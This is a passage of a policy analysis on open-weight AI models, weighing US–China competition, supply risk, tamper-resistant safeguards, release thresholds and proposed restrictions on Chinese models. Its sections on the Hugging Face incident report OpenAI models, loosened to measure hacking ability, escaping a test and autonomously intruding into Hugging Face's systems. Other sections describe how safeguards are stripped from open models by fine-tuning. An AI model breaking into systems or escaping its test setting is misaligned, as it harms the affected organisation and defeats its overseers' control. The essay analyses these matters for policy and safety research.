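An American supplier is not obviously safer for non-Americans. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, as Lambert and Xu (2026) note in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. The government later reversed the order, but IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites a Politico report that the order had unnerved executives involved in selling American AI abroad. Those were closed models, which a government can cut off overnight, but American companies can also stop releasing open models.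 Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that many national AI projects will need a new base model if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed. Six of the projects it tracks, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, had used Mistral's models instead. The supply argument gives those countries a reason to have several suppliers, and is a reason to prefer American models only for Americans.

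### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, in November 2026, which is the clearest evidence that strong Chinese models are still coming out. Z.ai has also released models regularly. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Interconnects included a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in its October round-up of open releases, but "Flash" usually means a smaller, faster model, so this is weaker evidence that DeepSeek publishes its best work.

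Alibaba, the supplier with the most derivatives, has long been more selective and has the clearest record of withholding models. In 2025 it kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private while releasing those of many smaller models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. This shows that Alibaba still publishes strong models, but they may not be its strongest.

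The Chinese government may now matter more than the companies' own plans. By early July 2026, officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Xi then spoke in favour of openness in Shanghai on 17 July. Some people took the speech as a promise of more open releases, but Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that Xi's next point was the need for security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

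*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging compromise in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. This would affect far fewer people than a general ban, because models under ten billion parameters make up most downloads. Start-ups that need the strongest available model would have the most to lose.

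On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an online interface. Foreign customers could then rent a Chinese model but not download it, which would remove the main attraction of an open model. The draft would also restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). That could affect general models as well as specialised tools, since a model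 that programs well is often good at finding vulnerabilities.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responded that month with a paper on what the change could mean for countries seeking control over their own AI. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* says the draft "signaled a potential shift" in Beijing's approach. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) had gone further in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicting that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

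Events since then are harder to interpret. On 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. So the government is willing to let leading companies publish, but expects them to register first. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later. That release is evidence against an immediate closure, but the controls were still a draft, and a company expecting stricter rules would have had reason to publish quickly.

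China also has practical reasons to keep releasing open weights. They ease its shortage of computing and, as Cheung and Wang explain, give Chinese chip makers a model to design for. If Chinese companies could serve the whole world from their own data centres, they would have less need to publish their weights. For now, they seem more likely to close only their top models than to close all of them, and Moonshot's next model after K3.1 Pro will be a better test of this than K3.1 Pro was.

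### How far existing downloads protect users

Nobody in Beijing can disable a copy of Qwen on a server in São Paulo, and later licence changes usually don't apply to it. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so new terms would cover only new versions. Chinese open weights are therefore a much safer dependency than a closed model or a shipment of chips.

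How much a halt would hurt depends on what the model is used for. A company that uses Qwen to sort customer complaints may be satisfied with the same version for years. A start-up selling a programming assistant would lose customers within months, because its rivals would move to better models. A researcher falls between the two, because an unchanging model is good for repeating an experiment, but results from an old model may not apply well to current systems.

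Users could also switch to the next best open model. Ergo is about three months behind K3.1 Pro, so a sudden halt to Chinese releases would set users of the largest models back by roughly that much, plus the work of switching. This loss is fairly small because an American company released a competitive model. The supply argument therefore justifies keeping a good alternative available, but not outcompeting China, since even a model slightly worse than the Chinese ones provides most of the protection.

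But the alternative has to last. American companies release open models partly because of competition from China, so they might release fewer if that competition ended. In Interconnects, Lambert proposed investing in organisations that exist to release open models and have no closed product to protect.

### How Lambert's view has changed

Lambert still favours American open models, but he now expects less of them. In an April 2026 episode of *Interconnects*, he predicted that open models would not keep up with closed ones in every area. By September, in his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), he was describing open models as tools that businesses would adapt for particular jobs, as a complement to strong closed models. The ATOM essay had given them a larger role, calling for open models at the frontier and describing them as the foundation of AI research.

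Lambert has also changed what he works on and now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on post-training, the stages that turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. His *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that this work is becoming too expensive for most researchers, much as training base models had by early 2023. If so, an excellent American base model would help academics less than it would have in 2025, and the original estimate of $100 million to $500 million is probably too low.

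Lambert's confidence about security has weakened too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. Lambert responded in Interconnects with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, where he admitted that an open model of that level was a harder case than earlier scares because the danger to computer systems was no longer hypothetical. In June, he and Xu still called a ban on open models "a grave mistake." He published another Interconnects essay, "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?", in late October after a run of critical software vulnerabilities.

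## The case from safety: better-protected models from American developers

In an article published on 24 September 2026, as a summit between Trump and Xi opened in Washington, Hedlin argued that safety is a reason for the United States to publish more open-weight models. People who worry about AI safety usually want fewer. Hedlin accepted that users can often remove a model's safeguards and that developers cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. He cited an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. But he thought that if America gave up on open models, the risks would remain and would come from models it had no part in making.

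### Hedlin's three claims

Hedlin first claims that American developers can build better safeguards than anyone else and spread them. He cites the country's strength in safety research, its talent and its share of the world's computing capacity, which he puts at 75%. The safeguards he has in mind are methods that remove dangerous abilities from a model and guardrails that users cannot easily take out. Both would reach other countries through American models. The United States could also share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

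The nuclear comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is. A government that fits a better lock to its own warheads wants the lock to hold, while someone who downloads a model to misuse it wants to remove the safeguard and has the file to work on. America's computing capacity shows only that its companies could do this research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

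The second claim is that without American open-weight models, the remaining open models would be less protected. Hedlin argues that closed models cannot replace them because they often lack the low price and the control that attract companies to open ones. He says China might then spread "more dangerous models" everywhere, and cites GLM-5.2 as an example, based on an assessment by CAISI.

Chinese developers do pay some attention to the problem, whatever the test results for particular models. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), the company will test every model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its online service, since people who download the weights won't have them. It then sorts models into three tiers.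 A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model in a given area of risk can be released after ordinary safety tests. One that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only when tests show that it is well below the company's limits for unacceptable risk.

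Liu doubts that companies will always keep voluntary promises like these when they conflict with commercial interests, and the policy is too new to have a record. Its tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a stronger American open model would raise the level at which DeepSeek's extra scrutiny begins, which is awkward for Hedlin.

### Whether comparable models make agreement easier

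Open models will probably need different rules from closed ones. Hedlin's third claim is that two countries will agree on those rules more easily if both publish powerful weights, because each would be giving up something similar. If America proposed limits on open models but had none capable enough to be covered, China could reasonably suspect an attempt to cripple its industry.

This is the most persuasive of the three claims, but it only requires American models to match Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo already gives the United States something to bargain with. Pulling far ahead would reverse the imbalance and give Beijing the stronger reason to propose strict limits.

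The two governments would also have different interests even if their models were equally strong. The Wire China (2026) considers coordination on open-weight safety technically feasible even with little trust, but notes that Chinese policymakers value open models as a way to modernise industry and reduce the effect of American chip controls. The United States has no equivalent need, so a limit on open releases would hurt China more. The article also warns that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

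China has its own reasons to want some control. Webster points out that the country's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasize development and security equally. Negotiators could appeal to that commitment whether or not America had a leading open model.

### What Hugging Face needed

Other advocates argue that open weights make the world safer because defenders can use them. Frank expects that a country with easy access to open models will find and patch security flaws faster. The best example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

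Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The disclosure was published before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. The intruder's log contained more than 17,000 events. Staff wanted AI agents to read it, put the events in order, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

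Hugging Face's investigators started with closed models, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own servers. The company says its use of AI agents cut the job from days to hours. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, on the company's servers.

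Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The intruders were closed American models, which OpenAI had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure what they could do (OpenAI, 2026). The incident is therefore little help in judging whether open or closed models are more dangerous, but it is good evidence that a defender can be worse off when its only capable models belong to someone else.

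Developers of closed models can fix part of this problem. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. That should reduce refusals, but a company would still have to send sensitive logs to a supplier, and it might lose time during an attack if it had not applied in advance.

The incident is weaker evidence that the model should be American. An American company analysed the attack with a Chinese model, and the disclosure doesn't mention trying an American open one. An American equivalent would matter most to organisations that refuse to run Chinese software or aren't allowed to, such as a defence contractor. They need a model good enough to analyse an attack, which doesn't require it to outperform every Chinese release.

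The example is also in tension with Hedlin's first claim. He wants American developers to remove dangerous hacking abilities from their open models, but a model without those abilities might have been useless to Hugging Face. David Sacks drew the opposite lesson from the incident. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily, and noted that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Both men want America to lead in open models, but to win over defenders, Sacks would loosen the restrictions that Hedlin wants to make permanent.

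### Whether safer models displace riskier ones

Hedlin's argument assumes that a well-protected American model would replace a less protected Chinese one. This is plausible for law-abiding developers. If the Brazilian company with the hospital tool switched from Qwen to an American model that refused harmful requests more reliably, everyone who used its product would benefit. The switch would prevent some accidents and some casual misuse by people who use the product without modifying it.

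Someone who wants help with a serious crime can compare all the available models and pick whichever is most useful once its safeguards are removed. Releasing a safer model leaves the others available. The public's protection against a determined attacker therefore depends on the worst available model, and may not improve even if the average model becomes much safer.

The Centre for Future Generations already counts thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face whose guardrails have all been deliberately removed. An article in Tech Policy Press on government testing reports that removal can take minutes. It describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model for help starting a pandemic and got an answer. This shows that the model no longer refused the request, but not that the answer would have worked.

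Old weights also stay in circulation. How long an old model remains dangerous probably depends on the subject. Its value to hackers should fall as software companies patch the flaws it can find, but the facts of biology it has learned won't change.

American success could still help indirectly by persuading Chinese companies to publish fewer models. The least protected models would then fall behind the frontier. But Chinese companies could just as easily respond to lost users by releasing stronger models, and their shortage of computing power would still give them a reason to publish. Hedlin's case needs evidence of how these companies would respond, but he offers none.

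American leadership could also make matters worse. If an American company published the world's most capable open model and its safeguards could be removed in an afternoon, attackers would have a better tool than before. The argument therefore depends much more on whether safeguards can survive modification than on whether American developers include them.

### Whether safeguards can survive modification

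Most safeguards in use today cannot withstand tampering. Developers usually add them after the main training run, when the model already has dangerous abilities, by teaching it to refuse to use them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with up to 40 settings per attempt, and counted only results that left the model's general ability largely intact. All 21 models ended above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests.

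Meta's models were also vulnerable, as were the hardened versions, all of which started from a Llama model. This weakens the argument that American models are already a safer foundation. Hossain and colleagues also note that inventors of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred steps.

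A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biology that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed any document with enough suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a looser version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

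That is a large improvement on a very low base. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for an attacker who already had a suitable dataset. Getting that dataset may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, part of a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Assembling a dataset of actual dangerous knowledge would take expertise that most attackers lack. The filter could therefore stop an amateur while barely slowing a well-staffed laboratory.

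Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins, so the filter was quite precise. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing sequences restored its performance for about $80. The researchers already had the removed data, whereas the difficulty of obtaining such data might protect a language model.

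Two other studies have improved on simple filtering, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases and left the rest of each document in place. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 as much compute. An attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to undo the token-level filtering as to undo a leading method of removing knowledge from a model after training.

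Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on these documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens to undo filtering alone | Tokens to undo filtering plus suppression |
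|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage grows from threefold to twentyfold, an encouraging trend if it continues in models a thousand times larger. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about a hundredth of one percent of what the largest model saw in training. (The counts look tiny beside the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which recovers quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it factual questions.)

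None of this work depended on America winning the competition in open models. Glarou and Jaggi are at a Swiss university, Britain's AI Security Institute took part in both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study, and Rathi works at Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. All four teams published their methods, so Alibaba could use them in its next model. Having strong open developers of its own would give America a better chance of seeing the methods used at full scale, because only the company that trains a model can decide what to leave out of the training data.

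O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and that no defence they tried withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. The researchers suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Knowledge about pathogens fits the first description fairly well, but hacking does not, because it draws on the same programming skill that most customers are paying for.

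An American developer could therefore publish a model that contains little information about pathogens but can still analyze an attacker's logs. Hugging Face could have used such a model in July, and it would give Hedlin much of what he wants on biological weapons. But it would be as useful to hackers as any other equally capable open model.

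## The case against releasing the most capable weights from any country

A developer who cannot build safeguards that survive modification can still keep a dangerous model away from criminals by not publishing its weights. Several prominent writers on AI safety want both American and Chinese developers to do this. Most of them would accept most of today's releases and have developers withhold weights only above a release threshold, a level of dangerous capability.

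### Why a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay

Developers do not know everything a model can do when they release it. Users keep finding new abilities for months as they connect the model to better tools or train it further. The developer of a closed model can respond by adding a filter, suspending accounts or withdrawing the model. Moonshot has none of these options for downloaded copies of Kimi K3, and it is less likely to hear about a problem because it cannot see how people use them.

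The two possible mistakes therefore do different amounts of harm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model would let an amateur cause a disaster, and that six more months of testing would settle the question. Waiting has a 99% chance of keeping a harmless model from the public for six months, while publishing at once has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster that the developer cannot undo. Waiting is the better choice if the disaster would be more than about a hundred times as bad as the delay. A pandemic would plausibly be that bad, but a rise in phishing emails probably wouldn't, so the argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others. It also assumes that the tests would find the danger, since otherwise waiting would only delay the same risk.

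### Who holds the view, and where they would draw the line

Dario Amodei made his version of this case in the reply that Anthropic published in July 2026. Misuse is his second fear, after the military use of AI by an authoritarian government. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed ones, and adds that "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". For example, he worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic weapon quickly, while the defence would take years even if it went well.

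Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doesn't name a threshold or say what should happen to a model that fails, though such tests have little point unless failure can stop the release. He accepts that tests might show some powerful open models to be safe, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

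The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that he saw no sign of safeguards against biological misuse in K3. He thought it would be "foolish to depend on such safeguards" anyway, since someone would remove them once the weights were released. He expected K3 to help hackers only somewhat, but he was more worried about biology, where he thought not much might happen "until suddenly quite a lot happens".

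Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, agrees with them only in part. In a post on X that onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, he guessed that open models at K3's level make the world slightly but not noticeably more dangerous, and that the added danger would become noticeable with some later model. He said he might accept the release of a K3-level model, and he called talk of banning open source "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion".

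Ball's stronger objection is to a world dominated by open-weight models, which he thinks would probably end in "full AI communism". He expects free models to discourage investment in AI until the state has to provide AI as a public service. He wrote that when he worked in government, people who wanted faster AI progress lobbied him for a federal data centre costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

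This economic prediction is in tension with the safety case. If free models reduce investment at the frontier, dangerous capabilities will arrive later, which many people worried about safety would welcome. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert agrees with Ball about investment but likes the result, partly because it gives society more time to solve hard problems. Ball also works for a company that makes its money from closed models.

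Lambert leads the campaign for American open models, but even he thinks some weights should stay private for a while. He wrote that publishing a model "truly alone at the frontier" would pose serious risks, and gave Claude Mythos when it was announced in April as an example, but he thought publishing it in July would have done relatively little harm. Lambert attributes much of the danger to a model's lead over others, while Amodei is more concerned with what it can do. The difference matters most in biology. Software companies can fix many of the flaws a new model can find if they have a few months' warning, but a model that could help start a pandemic would still be dangerous after five others had caught up with it.

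In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander also relies on the lead of closed models. He doubts that open weights can last in the long run but sees no need for an immediate ban, because a lead of about six months would give people time to prepare. Six months now looks like an overestimate, since K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind at its release by Raschka's measure.

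*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviews practice in several jurisdictions and finds no common standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model. It proposes tiered release, with more openness for models that pass a rigorous risk assessment. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar proposal and suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That would preserve part of the benefit to research, but each user's copy could leak.

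### Misuse so far

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were targeting other people with automated tools designed for testing an organisation's own defences. They combined the tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers reportedly used one of the tools to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

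The NCSC's account is good evidence that people now use open models in real attacks, but much weaker evidence for withholding the most capable weights. Martin's report does not separate the use of open models from resold access to closed ones, and it does not name the models or their countries of origin. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. A limit on releasing the most capable models might not have covered the cheap ones these attackers used. But developers can't take back open models after releasing them, whereas a company that catches someone reselling access to a closed model can close the account.

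It is also unclear how much AI has added to the total number of attacks. Earlier that month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, officials said that AI was uncovering vulnerabilities at a surging rate but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Some of the people who used AI in their attacks might have attacked without it.

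Public evidence on biological risk is limited and comes mostly from tests and demonstrations. Mowshowitz complains that nobody routinely tests open models for this risk. The closest result he could find was from a benchmark of judgment in computational biology, on which K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, while Claude Fable refused most of the questions. Skill in legitimate biology doesn't show that a model could help make a weapon. But the lack of a known attack isn't very reassuring either, because the people who want a threshold are mainly worried about models stronger than today's.

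### If China publishes anyway

Advocates of American open models reply that restraint is pointless if a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous model a month later. This is partly right, because a second model that is no better at anything harmful adds little risk. But models with similar overall scores can differ in how much they help attackers. Lambert ranked K3 just above SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in general performance, but a security tester whom Mowshowitz quotes found K3 worse than Grok on most of his security benchmarks. An American company could therefore match K3 in general ability and still give hackers a better tool than any they could already download.

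Chinese companies can also say that the other side will publish anyway. DeepSeek's new risk policy comes close to making this argument a rule, since the company will scrutinise a model less if a stronger open one already exists. Both countries could be right about each other, in which case neither would achieve much by holding back alone, and they would have to hold back together.

How hard it would be to get both countries to withhold their most capable weights depends on the danger. If mainly market share is at stake, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by publishing while the other holds back, so each has a reason to break a promise not to publish. A model that could help start a pandemic is different, because the country that published it would endanger its own people. A government that took that danger seriously would want to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do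 the same, which game theorists call an assurance game. Amodei reasons similarly. He says testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because it would benefit too.

Some people would ignore any agreement. Lambert believes that governments cannot effectively ban digital products, least of all from bad actors, and that strict rules would lead the world to think it no longer had to prepare. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares the first point to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. It answers that gun bans have greatly improved public safety, and that people who want a dangerous model would need a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company, both of which American law can reach. The point about hosting is more convincing for a model with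 trillions of parameters, which few criminals could run at home, than for a small one that people can pass around on a memory stick. Even for the large model, a criminal might find a hosting company in a country that does not enforce the ban.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

According to The Wire China, American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics planned for the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, that would rule out publishing those models, though Bessent may have been thinking of stolen closed models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental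 dialogue on AI.

Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that by July both governments were signalling that they would restrict open-weight models. But they were acting separately, and Uren describes the American measures as a way to protect investment in American frontier models. If one government is mainly protecting its companies, the two may find it hard to agree on restrictions even though both want them.

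The September summit in Washington does not seem to have produced anything on open models. The White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Its fact sheet did not define an incident, according to The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two agreements and does not mention open weights. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

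Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A binding limit on what companies in both countries may publish would be hard to reconcile with that position. The incident channel could still be useful. If Chinese researchers found that a published model could break into widely used software, a quick warning would give American companies time to fix the software.

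An agreement on publishing weights would be easier to check than one on training, because a company cannot publish weights in secret. But people would already have the weights by the time the other government noticed a breach, so the two countries would need a way to compare test results before release. They would also need other countries with capable developers, such as France, to join. Beijing may restrict its best models without an agreement, through the export controls it proposed in October, but it could relax those controls at any time.

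### Concentrated power and the failures of closed models

Keeping the strongest models private leaves control of them to a few companies and the governments that can give those companies orders. Lambert thinks any single company would probably struggle to control such an important technology safely, and he wants more people to have a say in how it develops. The essay *Responsibility follows control*, by a self-described supporter of open weights, asks whether restrictions would make anyone safer "or mainly concentrate power in the largest AI labs".

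David Sacks more bluntly accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) also reports a critic's second-hand claim that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. The concern about a handful of companies controlling the best models doesn't depend on that claim being true.

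A release threshold would concentrate little power at first, because most open models would fall below it. But if the threshold stayed fixed while closed models improved, their lead over open models could grow from months to years, and power would become more concentrated. Supporters can answer that the threshold should rise as defences improve, and the Centre for Future Generations wants decisions to depend on current conditions. But raising the threshold this way works better for hacking than for biology, where defences improve slowly. A threshold for biological risk might have to stay low for a long time, during which the public would have to trust the companies whose models exceed it.

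Closed models have also failed in serious ways. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and the attackers in the NCSC's account used resold access to closed models as well as open ones. A rule for open models alone would not have covered OpenAI's models or the resold access. Amodei's proposal covers closed models too, but it concentrates on tests before release, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. The developers of powerful closed models therefore need outside supervision well before they have anything to release. Because its weights were closed, though, OpenAI could at least stop running its models or change them after the intrusion.

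## The case for restricting or testing Chinese models

A release threshold would apply to Meta as much as to Moonshot, but many politicians in Washington want rules aimed at Chinese models. American law is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, so most of these rules would control who may use a model rather than who may publish one.

Some supporters of restrictions compare Chinese open models with network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company whose products American phone companies bought because they were cheap and later had to remove. They would keep the models out of government and critical systems such as power grids, or out of the American market altogether. Others think a model's nationality is a poor guide to its danger, and would put every sufficiently capable model through the same safety tests. They would let a hospital use Kimi K3 if it passed, but supporters of restrictions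 would still object that its developer answers to the Chinese government.

If the US government could keep Chinese models out of the places where they might do serious harm, it would have less reason to outcompete them elsewhere, even though restrictions cannot make American models better.

### Proposals before and after Kimi K3

The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models a year before K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials worked on four measures in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. It also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director discussed an advisory to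 discourage American companies from using the labs' technology. The White House considered an executive order to let companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. The executive order would have been close to a ban, because no host can guarantee the security of any large model, even an American one. The Entity List might have done less than its supporters hoped. Axios's sources expected a listing to cut off American access to a lab's models, but Zhipu (Z.ai) is already on the list, and Hugging Face still ran its GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The list mainly limits what Americans can supply to a company, and downloading a free file doesn't supply the company with anything.

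Kimi K3 revived the effort. Some opponents of restriction, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the administration by then. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the ideas officials floated that summer, among them a declaration of national emergency to restrict transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators.

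By 24 July the White House had chosen a narrower public position. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* describes it as defending open models while alleging theft. Michael Kratsios praised legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation, but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through covert, large-scale distillation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did this. Moonshot denied the charge, and Nathan Lambert thought Fable was unlikely to have contributed to K3, given the timing.

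This position allowed the administration to threaten Chinese companies without turning against open models in general, but it also shifted the debate from safety to theft. Proof of theft would be a reason to punish Moonshot, but it would not show that K3 endangers its users, and an honestly trained model could be just as dangerous. The Just Security essay argues that American companies should take complaints about theft to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. That would be a fairer process, but the commission probably couldn't stop people from downloading a model, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that its power over imports covers only physical goods, not digital files.

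In a letter to the commerce secretary on 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) went further, asking for tighter controls on chip exports, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, and support for an American open ecosystem. He was especially worried that defence contractors were writing military software with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent was based on Kimi. He also thought a ban would send an "unmistakable demand signal" to American developers.

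Cotton predicts that customers at home and abroad "will prefer an American option", although earlier in the letter he complains that they are choosing Chinese models because these are cheaper and good enough. Both claims can be true if America offers models at a similar price, so his ban depends heavily on the last of his three requests.

In August the White House finished a framework for testing powerful models before release, but it covers only closed models that companies submit voluntarily. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that, under its text, the framework cannot be read as restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Kyle Chan of Brookings inferred that the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese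 competition.

### What the government has adopted

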